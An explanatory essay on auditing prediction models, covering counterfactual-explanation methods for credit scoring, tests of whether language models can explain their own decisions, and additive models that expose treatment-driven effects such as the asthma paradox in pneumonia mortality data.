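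They note that the examples can expose "odd edge-cases" to people debugging a model. One of their own examples shows why finding such cases takes more than reading the suggestions. For an unmarried 22-year-old woman who works 45 hours a week, one suggestion for reaching a predicted income above $50,000 cuts her hours to 33, but also changes her age to 47, her marital status to married and her job to white-collar. The model may favour shorter hours, or the other changes may have been enough to make up for them. Restoring the 45 hours while keeping the other changes, then comparing the two scores, would show which.

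### Models without a useful slope

The score of a random forest or a set of boosted trees is flat between cut-offs, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. In *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018) used the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which needs no slopes, to minimise the same objective as Wachter and colleagues. The algorithm keeps a small group of trial inputs and repeatedly tries to replace the worst with a better one, often on the far side of the others.

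One study generated counterfactuals for 5,000 applications from HELOC, an anonymised set of home equity credit applications released by the scoring company FICO. Its four models were 71% to 74% accurate, but the average number of features changed in a counterfactual was 1.5 for boosted trees, 2.5 for a linear support vector machine, 4.9 for logistic regression and 8.9 for a neural network. The support vector machine and logistic regression are both linear, so whether a model is linear cannot fully explain these differences. When an explanation lists nine changes, a reader will easily overlook one that goes in an unexpected direction.

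Mc Grath and colleagues shortened the explanations by about 11% on average by weighting the distance to favour features closely related to repayment. This makes an auditor less likely to see a minor feature with a strange effect. They also generated counterfactuals for approved applicants to show how close each had come to rejection, which helps an auditor. If one showed that an applicant would have been rejected with higher savings, it would reveal the same dip as advice to save less.

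Random search is simpler still. Growing Spheres draws random inputs increasingly far from the applicant until the model approves one. Evolutionary search combines and alters candidates, keeping those that no other candidate beats on every goal. One such method, MOC, balances the size of the change, the number of features changed, and closeness to the target score and to real data. A third approach starts from a real person. NICE finds a similar person with the desired decision and swaps that person's features into the application one at a time, while the What-If method described earlier returns the nearest real record unchanged.

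Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, tested whether disadvantaged groups had to make larger changes than others. They compared What-If, NICE and MOC on four credit datasets and the census data, using logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. All 3,357 counterfactuals they generated changed the decision. What-If significantly increased the burden on disadvantaged groups, while MOC left almost no gap in distance or in the number of features changed. Cavus and Yardimci attribute this to What-If's dependence on existing records, which are scarcer for some groups.

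Cavus and Yardimci found no significant difference between the three model types and conclude that the search method matters more than the model. But with only five datasets and a p-value of 0.058 for distance, a real difference between models is quite possible. Still, the result for the search methods means that two auditors could examine the same model and report different gaps because they used different software.

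### Exact search

None of these methods can prove that it has found the smallest change, or that no change exists. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, do both for linear models. Their problem is

minimise cost(a) subject to w · (x + a) ≥ 0 and a ∈ A(x)

where w holds the model's coefficients, including a constant, a is the change, and A(x) contains the changes open to this person. For example, A(x) may allow education to rise but not fall. Each feature can take only values on a grid, and a yes-or-no variable marks which value the solution uses. This makes the problem an integer program, for which good solvers exist. In their experiments, the solver took less than 0.1 seconds to return the cheapest change or a proof that there was none.

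One method for generating counterfactuals measures the cost of a change in percentiles. Under one of its cost functions, a cost of 0.25 means that the applicant must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles, for instance from the median to the 75th percentile. To list several options, the method finds one solution, rules out that combination of features, and solves again. A proof that no change would lead to approval is also useful. In one credit model, some people could never be approved because a feature recorded whether they had ever defaulted. A feature that recorded only recent defaults would have made it possible for them to be approved later.

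Linear models have no dips, so exact search can reveal more in other models. *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) extends it to tree ensembles and neural networks. For trees, extra variables record which final group the changed applicant falls into in each tree. The method also recommends an order for the changes. In the paper's invented loan data, raising job skill by 1 raises income by 6, so an applicant told to increase both should start with job skill and may need to do nothing further.

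An exact answer can still be strange because of the data. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) applies integer programming to the HELOC data and discusses an explanation in which the only problem with an application is an external risk estimate of −9, the code for "No bureau record". The applicant could reasonably contest a rejection based on that code.

Almost all the algorithms return the same kind of statement, that the decision would differ if certain features took new values and everything else stayed the same. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that no method can meet three conditions at once: always returning an answer, using only values the applicant does not already have, and guaranteeing that those values change the decision whatever her other features are. Odd advice to one applicant therefore shows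 how the model behaves near that applicant, and further runs are needed to see how far that behaviour extends.

### Staying near real data

The smallest change that gets an application approved can make it unlike any the bank has received. Some methods therefore require the counterfactual to resemble real data, usually by using an autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks: one compresses a record into a few numbers, and the other reconstructs the record from them. After training on real applications, the second network tends to produce realistic ones. The search changes the compressed numbers, reconstructs an application and scores it, repeating these steps until the model approves one. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) adapts this method to credit data by using different probability distributions for counts and for positive amounts.

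Realistic advice usually requires a larger change than the smallest one that would get the application approved. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, prove that in an ideal case, with a perfect model of the data, the realistic change is at most twice as large as the smallest one. They expect a larger gap in practice because real autoencoders make errors. If the autoencoder reconstructs rare applications badly, the search will also hardly ever consider them.

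### Advice to pay late more often

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared three of these approaches on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers with ten features. Three of the features count late payments by how late they were. One applicant was 36 years old, had three dependants and was rejected by a linear model. The three searches suggested the following changes, among others:

| | 30–59 days late | 60–89 days late | 90 or more days late | Monthly income |
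| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2,700 |
| Random search (Growing Spheres) | 2.77 | 0.25 | 4.08 | 2,699.92 |
| Integer programming | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2,700 |
| Autoencoder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,753.82 |

The counterfactual generated by integer programming has one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late and two more payments 60 to 89 days late. Pawelczyk and colleagues consider this inconsistent advice and report a similar pattern in many of the generated explanations. They prefer the counterfactual generated by the autoencoder, which removes all the late payments. This is clearly better advice, though the applicant cannot undo past late payments.

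Odd advice is more useful for learning about the model. In a linear model, an extra late payment can help only if its coefficient favours approval. Ustun and colleagues' software first discards every change whose direction disagrees with the sign of the coefficient, so when it suggested more payments 60 to 89 days late, the model must have rewarded them. This effect is in the wrong direction and, because the model is linear, is the same for every applicant.

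### Testing whether the model or the search is responsible

With other models and search methods, the direction of a suggested change is much weaker evidence about the model's behaviour, but one extra run is often enough to check for a fault. This run uses the suggested application with only the suspicious feature returned to its original value, which here gives 2, 0 and 4 late payments in the three categories. If the model rejects this application, it approves someone with two additional late payments and rejects an otherwise identical person without them. That is a fault in the model, regardless of how the search found it. If the model approves the application, the extra late payments were unnecessary, and comparing the two scores shows whether they helped at all.

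A useful next check is to vary that feature alone over its whole range, starting once from the original application and once from the suggested one. The two curves show whether the effect runs in the wrong direction or is non-monotone. If the curves run in opposite directions, the effect depends on the other features that the search changed.

A second generator can provide a further check if it is free to make the same change. The random search also raised the number of payments 60 to 89 days late. Its increase of 0.25 is impossible for a whole-number count, but the direction agrees. For a linear model, the nearest approved point in straight-line distance changes each feature in proportion to its coefficient, so an exact search using that distance would get every sign right. A random search only lands near that point, and its smallest changes may have the wrong sign. The increase of 0.08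 in payments 90 or more days late therefore needs its own test before anyone relies on it. The autoencoder's result is not evidence against the effect, because that search favours applications resembling those of approved people, who mostly pay on time.

The remaining check is to train the model again. If the effect disappears with a new random sample of the data, the original model probably picked up chance variation. If it survives in new linear models but not in boosted trees, the linear form may be the cause. Some evidence already exists for the late payments. Ustun and colleagues trained their own logistic regression on 112,500 records from the same dataset. One change suggested for a 28-year-old was to go from zero to one payment 60 to 89 days late. Two research groups got the same strange sign from separately trained linear models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training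 run.

The shared data could still be the cause. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' histogram of the advice from integer programming, the axis for the number of payments 60 to 89 days late runs to 100, but it ends at 10 for borrowers whom the model correctly approved. Counts near 100 are implausible and may be codes for missing information, like the −9 in the HELOC data.

Some invented numbers show how such codes could reverse a sign. Suppose that among ordinary borrowers, each payment 30 to 59 days late and each payment 90 or more days late adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default. Suppose also that a few hundred records have the code 98 in all three columns, and that the log-odds for these people are only 3 higher than average. To fit these records, the three coefficients must add up to about 0.03. The two coefficients above already add up to 1, so the coefficient for payments 60 to 89 days late must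 be about −0.97, and those payments appear to reduce risk. An analyst can test this explanation by removing the records with impossible counts and retraining the model. If the sign turns positive, the remedy is to clean the data.

### Several good models, different advice

For most datasets, many models have about the same accuracy but disagree on individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A bank may have had no strong reason to choose its model over the others, and if it later switches to another, for example by retraining, its earlier advice to applicants may no longer work.

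Pawelczyk and colleagues measured how often this happens. They define the rivals of a classifier f as all models of the same type whose training error is at most ε above that of f, with ε set to 0.05. They generated counterfactuals for one model and measured what share received the same decision from its rivals. They repeated the test between linear models and random forests, on both Give Me Some Credit and HELOC.

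Advice that stayed near real data survived a change of model more often in almost every comparison, and did slightly worse only when the model changed from a random forest to linear models on HELOC. The likely reason is that the smallest change ends just past the decision boundary, where a slight shift of the boundary undoes it, while advice near real data usually lies further inside the approved region. But staying near real data did not always help much. When the model changed from a linear model to random forests on HELOC, the plotted survival rates for all three methods were below roughly 15%.

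They also prove an upper bound on the cost of a change that satisfies two models, f and g, at once. The bound contains the average of |f(x) − g(x)| over the applicants whom at least one model rejects. Advice that satisfies both models can therefore have a high cost even when their overall accuracy is the same, if they score these applicants very differently.

These tests count approvals, but a strange effect can remain in a new model even when the advice that revealed it no longer leads to approval. The new model might reject the applicant with two extra late payments because its threshold is slightly stricter, yet still reward late payments. To find out whether a wrong-direction effect is common among good models, the bank could train twenty of them and count how many have it. If all twenty do, the cause probably lies in the data or the type of model. If only four do, the bank can pick one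 of the other sixteen with little or no loss of accuracy.

### Filters that hide the evidence

Most improvements to counterfactual advice work by excluding answers, including some that an auditor needs to see. Cavus and Yardimci keep protected features such as sex fixed, which makes sense for advice. If Wachter and colleagues had kept the students' race fixed, their search could not have shown that their network used it.

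Restrictions on direction have the same effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues constrained the integer program so that an applicant's debt ratio could only fall, but they put no such limit on late payments. If they had, the advice would have looked sensible, but the model would still have rewarded late payments. The HELOC settings in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* go further, restricting the direction of most changeable features for one of the compared methods. For instance, the number of accounts ever 60 days overdue may only go down.

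An auditor still needs some filters. Fractional payments and negative counts are of no use to her, and a strange score for a combination that never occurs may do no harm. The filters should exclude what is impossible but allow what is merely unexpected. The search should therefore rule out negative counts, but it should not require that late payments only fall, because that is the expectation she wants to test.

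Filtering suggestions after the search also helps. Mothilal and colleagues do this with causal rules, for example by removing suggestions in which someone gains a degree and gets younger. A lender can then send applicants only the suggestions that pass, keep the rest, and count them by feature and direction of change. Several hundred discarded suggestions to pay late more often would be hard to overlook, and collecting them would require no extra searches.

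### Asking a language model about its own decisions

If a language model makes the prediction, you can also ask it what would have changed its answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested this on texts such as film reviews. The researchers asked a model to reverse the sentiment of a paragraph with as few edits as possible, then checked the result against the model's own classification. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested a range of models and datasets. The models sometimes struggled to produce a counterfactual at all, and when they did, their own predictions for it often differed from the answer it was meant to produce.

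Neither test could show whether the edits were the smallest possible, because there are too many ways to rewrite a text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using tabular data with few possible inputs. In one task, a model had to predict from a person's age and education whether their income exceeded $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could ask for a prediction on every one. They did the same for house prices, with 1,600 combinations of four features, and for heart disease, with 1,936. From these predictions they could work out each model's complete decision boundary and the closest counterfactual for every case.

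They then asked seven language models to explain each prediction with a counterfactual, and entered the suggested values in a new conversation to see whether the prediction changed. They measured the size of each suggested change with Gower's distance, which for numeric features divides each change by the feature's range and averages the results. If the only change is two more bedrooms, on a scale from one to five, the result is 2/4 for that feature and 0.125 averaged over the four features. The excess distance is how much further a suggestion is from the original input than the closest counterfactual is.

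When Mayne and colleagues set no limit on the size of the change, the suggestions nearly always worked but changed the inputs much more than necessary. Suggestions from OpenAI's o3 changed its prediction every time, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the table in 46% of cases. Averaged over all models and tasks, only 2.9% of suggestions matched a closest counterfactual.

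When asked for the smallest possible change, the models often suggested changes too small to alter the prediction. On the income task, the average share of suggestions that changed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. The suggestions that worked were close to the decision boundary, and exact matches rose to 14.9%, but no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failed suggestions. Inconsistent predictions explained little. When they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle either, since the reasoning models picked the closest of four houses at least 98% of the time. However, in 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the changed case, and it wrote about the boundary as if it belonged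 to another model. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised the share of working suggestions only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

These seven models are now old. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models more often suggest edits that change their decisions. It also finds that a prompt built around rationales produced smaller edits, closer to the evidence people would pick, but these changed the decision less often, so an explanation that looks better can be less accurate.

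Both failures that Mayne and colleagues found make it harder to discover strange behaviour. A suggestion at the far end of the scale skips any dip along the way, and one that fails to change the prediction may describe a relationship the model does not have. Their full table of predictions would be much more useful to an auditor. She could check whether predicted income ever falls as education rises by reading across the 24 education levels for each age, without asking the model to explain anything.

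## Hospital death risk: curves that reflect treatment

An auditor can plot exactly what an additive model has learned about each feature, so she does not have to search for strange effects. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, recommends such models for hospitals partly because of an experience in the 1990s, when a strange rule about asthma led a research team to give up its most accurate model.

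### The asthma rule

The team wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care costs less and is safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks made the best predictions. The team compared models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77 on one of the project's datasets, but the network's lead was only about 0.02 on another.

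The project also tested a less accurate system that learned readable if-then rules. According to Caruana's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), one of those rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's chance of dying. The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients and often send them straight to intensive care. This works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

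The team could have repaired the neural network by retraining it without the asthmatics, removing the asthma feature, or relabeling the asthmatics as deaths to reflect how much care they had needed. But nobody could tell what else the network had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same asthma effect, but the team could repair it by changing one weight from negative to positive or zero.

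Caruana and colleagues are certain that the network had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have checked this with what-if probing, by scoring each patient once with asthma and once without. Repeating the test for every other feature would have revealed more unexpected patterns, though not those that appear only when several features change together. The team was right to worry, but it could have examined the network in more ways than the story suggests.

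### How treatment reverses an effect

An invented hospital shows how a dangerous condition can look protective:

| | Risk of death without intensive care | Risk with intensive care | Share who get it | Deaths in the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma | 20% | 6% | 95% | 6.7% |
| No asthma | 12% | 3.6% | 10% | 11.2% |

Asthmatics are more likely to die than other patients who get the same level of care. Yet the records show a lower death rate among asthmatics, because nearly all of them get intensive care. A model with no feature for treatment learns the figures in the last column and will pass any accuracy test on further records from the same hospital. If the hospital then uses the model to keep asthmatics out of intensive care, their risk of death rises to 20%.

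This is confounding by treatment. *From algorithms to action* (2022) states the general problem, which is that an outcome model assumes a fixed treatment policy, but doctors change that policy when they use the model to choose treatments. The model can therefore harm patients even if it was accurate in validation.

The doctors' explanation contains two mechanisms with different implications for triage. If asthmatics survive because they get more treatment after they arrive, their advantage would disappear if the hospital sent them home. If they survive because they arrive earlier in the illness, they are less sick on arrival, and part of the advantage would remain. The asthma effect in the data could be any mixture of the two.

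### Fitting and reading an additive model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a more accurate kind of additive model. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a function of one feature and each fᵢⱼ is a function of two.

The algorithm learns the one-feature functions first, and each starts flat. It fits a small tree that uses only age to the model's current errors, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age function. It does the same for each of the other features in turn, then returns to age. *InterpretML* (2019), which describes an open-source version of the method called the explainable boosting machine, explains that these small steps make the order of the features unimportant. If the steps were large, whichever of two correlated features came first would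 absorb most of the effect they share.

The algorithm next freezes the one-feature functions, computes the remaining errors, and ranks all pairs of features by how well they explain those errors. The pneumonia data have 46 features and so 46 · 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs. The algorithm adds ten of them, a number chosen by cross-validation, which tests each candidate number of pairs on patients left out of the fitting. The finished model therefore has 56 terms, which a doctor can view as 46 graphs and ten heat maps.

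Caruana and colleagues fitted the model to 100 random resamples of the patients. The final curve is the average of the 100 fits, with error bars extending one standard deviation in each direction.

Each function in the graphs averages zero over the training patients, so a value above zero raises a patient's risk above the baseline and a value below zero lowers it. If the baseline risk is 10%, the log-odds start at −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, which brings the risk to 13.6%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which brings the risk to 30%.

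Pairwise terms show where one feature's effect depends on another. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest and declines with age, probably because childhood and adult cancers differ. A plot of age alone would not show this reversal.

### The data and the accuracy comparison

The data cover 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, with 195,901 training patients and 3,956 features. The AUC scores were:

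| | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The differences in accuracy for pneumonia are small. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) later trained several models on five random splits of the same data. The additive model scored an average of 0.853 ± 0.006, and boosted trees that could combine features scored 0.848 ± 0.008. A hospital that chose the additive model would have given up no measurable accuracy, though these results do not establish that it is the better model.

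### Asthma, chest pain and heart disease

The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, which is a wrong-direction effect. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. Nobody knew about these other effects in the 1990s because the rule learner had not found them.

Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients get care earlier and get more of it. The evidence is weaker than for asthma, where the project's doctors confirmed that such patients usually go straight into hospital. The features cover patient history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, but not how soon treatment began or how intensive it was, so the data cannot confirm the explanation. Caruana and colleagues say they would edit the two terms only if further investigation supported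 it.

### The age curve

The function for age is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50. It rises slowly until 66, then quickly, reaching zero at about 70 and 0.35 at 86, and levels off at around 90. Three details of the curve do not fit a smooth biological process.

Risk jumps a little at 67. The error bars there are fairly narrow, so the jump may be real. Many of these patients would have retired at around 65, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that changes in activity, insurance or willingness to see a doctor could explain it. They find the second jump, at 86, harder to explain. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artifact of the model, since the error bars are wider from that age on.

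The curve falls above age 100, so the effect of age is non-monotone. Few patients are older than 95, and the error bars between 90 and 106 are wide enough to fit a flat line. Caruana and colleagues therefore think mild overfitting is the likely cause. They also mention that people who live past 100 may carry genes that help them survive. The fall should persist in a new sample of patients if genes explain it, but not if overfitting does.

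How much of this detail to believe depends partly on the fitting method. Caruana and colleagues also fitted an additive model with splines, which are smooth curves, and it missed most of the detail. Its accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression, so they concluded that the extra detail probably reflects real structure. The comparison by Chang and colleagues weakens this argument. On the same patients, their spline model scored 0.852 and their tree-based model scored 0.853, so the jumps in the age curve add almost nothing to accuracy.

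### The insurer and the triage nurse

Whether the asthma effect is an error depends on the decision the model is used for. An insurer setting money aside for future care needs to know what share of asthmatics will die with the care they usually get, which is 6.7% in the invented hospital. A model without the asthma effect would forecast this less accurately. A triage nurse needs to know the patient's risk of death if she sends them home, which is 20%. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the original model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before it guides treatment.

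*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) calls the nurse's number a prediction under intervention, and identifies three common ways of handling treatment that fail to produce it. The first, used by the pneumonia model, is to ignore treatment, which produces the asthma effect. The second is to train only on patients who did not get intensive care. In the invented hospital, that leaves 5% of the asthmatics, and doctors probably kept them out of intensive care because they looked unusually well. The third is to add treatment as a feature and set it to "none" when scoring a new patient. This has the same problem, because treated and untreated patients also differ in ways that the records do not capture.

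### Editing a term by hand

The simplest edit is to set the asthma function to zero. Each function averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not raise or lower predictions overall. An asthmatic then gets the score of an otherwise identical patient of average risk. In the invented hospital that would be about 11%, which is better than 6.7% but still far below 20%. An expert can also redraw the function so that asthma raises the risk, but has to choose the size of the increase because the data do not show it.

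Deleting the asthma feature and retraining would be worse than editing its effect. Wheezing and chronic lung disease often accompany asthma, so their functions would take over part of that effect, and nobody would recognise it there. Caruana advises leaving such features in, letting the model become as biased as it can, and editing it afterwards. But the training procedure is designed to share effects among correlated features, so the wheezing term may already include some of the benefit of asthmatics' treatment, which would remain after the edit.

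Another repair, suggested in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), is to add a feature that is highly correlated with asthma and retrain the model, which would then probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. This can work if the new feature captures the earlier or better care that asthma patients receive, and if the hospital knows its value at triage. Hours until the first antibiotic, for instance, would not be known by then.

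*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets users edit the curves on screen. A user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line through it, delete it, or make it monotone. To make it monotone, the program uses isotonic regression, weighting each part of the curve by its number of patients, so that the curve changes as little as possible. A monotone constraint instead restricts the model during training. After every edit, the program recalculates accuracy and shows which patients are affected. It also records the edits so that users can undo them.

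Wang and colleagues, whose team included a physician, edited their version of the pneumonia model. It originally gave patients over 100 about the same risk score as patients 30 years younger. The physicians feared that this would deprive very old people of care, so the team raised the scores to match those of slightly younger patients. Of the 5,000 patients in the sample, the edit affected 28, disproportionately women. It turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The predicted probability of death also jumped by 4.89 percentage points between ages 86 and 87, and the team replaced the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87. Finally, they removed the asthma effect. They describe this as conservative, since asthmatics may well need an above-average score.

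The small loss in accuracy is only partly reassuring. The test patients received the old treatment, so accuracy on their data doesn't measure whether an edit would save lives under a new policy. An edit that is right for triage may lower measured accuracy, because the unedited model better predicts outcomes under the old treatment.

The team's second model predicted which of 26,564 children would receive treatment for sepsis. Its score dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104°F. Wang and colleagues suspect that doctors wait to see whether fever medicine works in these children, so the treatment comes too late to appear in the records the model learned from. The physician flattened the dip, saying, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer." The score also fell when blood pressure dropped far below normal. Many such readings are probably measurement errors,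 but the physician raised the scores anyway because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that false alarms do more harm in prostate cancer screening, where the same dip might require a different edit.

Experts can also disagree about the facts. Seven data scientists tried the program on a loan model in which the predicted chance of repayment rose as debt went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level until 8%, and then fell. Five thought the initial rise made sense, because people without debts have little experience with loans. Two of the five flattened it anyway, one because they thought a model should not penalise people for having no debt. Another participant decided to keep it. One participant also worried that anyone behind the model could add whatever relationship they wanted. The edit history makes such changes easier to detect but, as Wang and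 colleagues admit, cannot prevent them.

### Dips at round numbers

An asthma diagnosis affects treatment, and so can a measurement that crosses a threshold, in which case the risk curve may dip at that threshold. Chang and colleagues found an example in data on 24,508 patients from MIMIC-II, a collection of intensive-care records. The predicted risk of death generally rose with high systolic blood pressure but dipped near 175, 200 and 225, which doctors use as treatment thresholds. Risk climbs as pressure approaches a threshold, falls once patients cross it and get stronger treatment, and then climbs again.

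Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, in *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (2022), looked for such patterns in the pneumonia data and three releases of the MIMIC records. A revised preprint, *Death by Round Numbers*, followed in November 2022, and an article in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Lengerich and colleagues distinguish discontinuities, which are sudden steps in risk near round numbers, from counter-causal paradoxes, which are stretches of the curve where sicker patients have lower risk than healthier ones because only the sicker ones get aggressive treatment.

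Their main example is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Among the pneumonia patients, the risk of death falls at extremely high creatinine levels, even after the model accounts for the other features. The curve bends sharply at 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre, according to the description of the preprint's code, listed in the software directory Ecosyste.ms as *Glass-box ML reveals biases in medical practice at round number thresholds*. Blood urea nitrogen, another kidney measure, behaves more as doctors would expect. In the 2015 model, levels below 30 carried low risk and levels from 50 to 200 carried higher risk. As with heart rate, a value of zero means the measurement is missing, and it is associated with reduced risk.

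The most persuasive evidence that treatment causes the bends is that they fall at round numbers. Kidney failure should not change abruptly at a creatinine level of exactly 5 milligrams per decilitre, which is 442 in the micromoles per litre that many countries use, but a doctor reading the chart may well act at 5. This could be tested in hospitals that report micromoles, where the bends should move to round numbers in that unit, such as 300 or 500, if treatment decisions cause them.

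If treatment explains the fall in risk, patients with moderately high creatinine may be dying because they do not get the care that sicker patients receive. Lengerich and colleagues estimate that this causes 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States. Their estimate assumes that the explanation is right and that the treatment works equally well in patients with milder kidney failure.

### Testing for a jump and for a dip

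The preprint's code includes one tool that searches for discontinuities and another that searches for non-monotone effects. A search through dozens of curves will nearly always find something, so an analyst also needs to know how often chance alone would produce a result as large. Ordinary statistical methods can test for each kind of effect.

To test for a jump, the analyst first takes a threshold c from a treatment guideline, without looking at the curve. She then fits

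log-odds of death = s(x) + δ · [x ≥ c] + terms for the other features

where x is the creatinine level, s is a smooth curve, and the bracket equals 1 for patients at or above the threshold and 0 for the rest. The number δ is the size of the jump. Finally, she divides δ by its standard error. If δ is −0.40 and its standard error is 0.15, the ratio is −2.67, and chance alone would produce a ratio this far from zero about 0.8% of the time.

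That is convincing for a threshold chosen in advance. If she had tried 50 thresholds and picked the best, a standard correction would require a probability below 0.05 / 50, or 0.1%, and the jump would not meet that limit. She should also repeat the test at values that no guideline mentions, such as 2.7 or 4.3. Jumps of similar size there would mean that the smooth curve fits badly and the jump at the guideline's threshold is not unusual.

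An analyst can test for a dip by comparing the data with the best-fitting curve that never falls. Suppose 100 of 400 patients with creatinine between 3 and 5 died, and 36 of 200 patients above 5. Because the death rate falls from 25% to 18%, isotonic regression replaces both rates with the pooled rate of 22.7% (136 of 600). She then runs several thousand simulations in which each patient has a 22.7% chance of dying, and counts how often the upper group's death rate is at least seven points below the lower group's. This happens in about 3% of simulations, which is only suggestive evidence of a dip. With four times as many patients and the same death rates, it would happen in fewer than one in 10,000.

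For a full additive model, she can adapt the retraining test from the census example. She makes the creatinine function monotone in a copy of the model and simulates deaths from that copy. This takes much longer than comparing two groups, but it also detects dips that the learning method produces by itself.

### Treatment, selection or noise

Learning methods do produce such dips. Chang and colleagues kept the real features of the intensive-care patients but replaced the recorded deaths with outcomes generated from a smooth spline model, so the true curve for blood pressure had no jumps. Tree-based additive models trained on these data still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. These are two of the three places where the real data seemed to show treatment thresholds, but here there was no treatment effect. A tree-based curve alone is therefore weak evidence for the treatment explanation,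 though that explanation may still be right, since the real dips may be deeper. In his slides, Caruana describes jumps at round numbers as "almost always due to human/social/policy effects", which seems too confident given this experiment.

Smooth methods have the opposite problem, because they can miss sharp changes in risk. In the same intensive-care data, risk drops sharply at the average used to fill in missing P/F ratios, the lung measure from the first section. The spline model could not represent such a narrow drop, so it bent the curve between 300 and 600 and underestimated those patients' risk. An analyst who sees a dip in one kind of model should therefore also fit the other kind and count the deaths around the dip directly.

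Unexpected relationships in clinical models are often due to noise. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model examined models trained on trial data by running them on chosen inputs. It found deliberately planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs. It also reported unexpected relationships that nobody had planted, but only about one in nine of these held in later patients, twice the rate for random pairs. Most of those that did not hold were still real features of the models, such as small steps in tree-based ones.

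For creatinine, the sample size is a concern. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4, when given the pneumonia model's creatinine graph and asked for surprising patterns, identified falls in risk above about 5.0 and again after about 10.4, with wide confidence intervals in both places. The pneumonia curve therefore cannot show whether these falls are real, and a fall in the same place in independent hospital data would be much stronger evidence.

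Selection can create a convincing dip even in a very large sample. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, applied an established pneumonia severity index to 18,715 cases from a New York hospital's electronic records. The death rate should rise with each of the index's five classes, but the healthiest class had almost twice the death rate of the second.

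Reading the charts revealed the reason. Some patients had arrived so ill that they died in the emergency department before anyone wrote down their symptoms, so the records made them look healthy before they died. Others did not have pneumonia. Hripcsak and colleagues then required a formal diagnosis and, for inpatients, a discharge summary. This left 1,935 cases, and the reversal shrank to within the margin of error. But the stricter rules may also have removed some of the sickest patients, since the death rate in the most severe class was lower than in the original study of the index.

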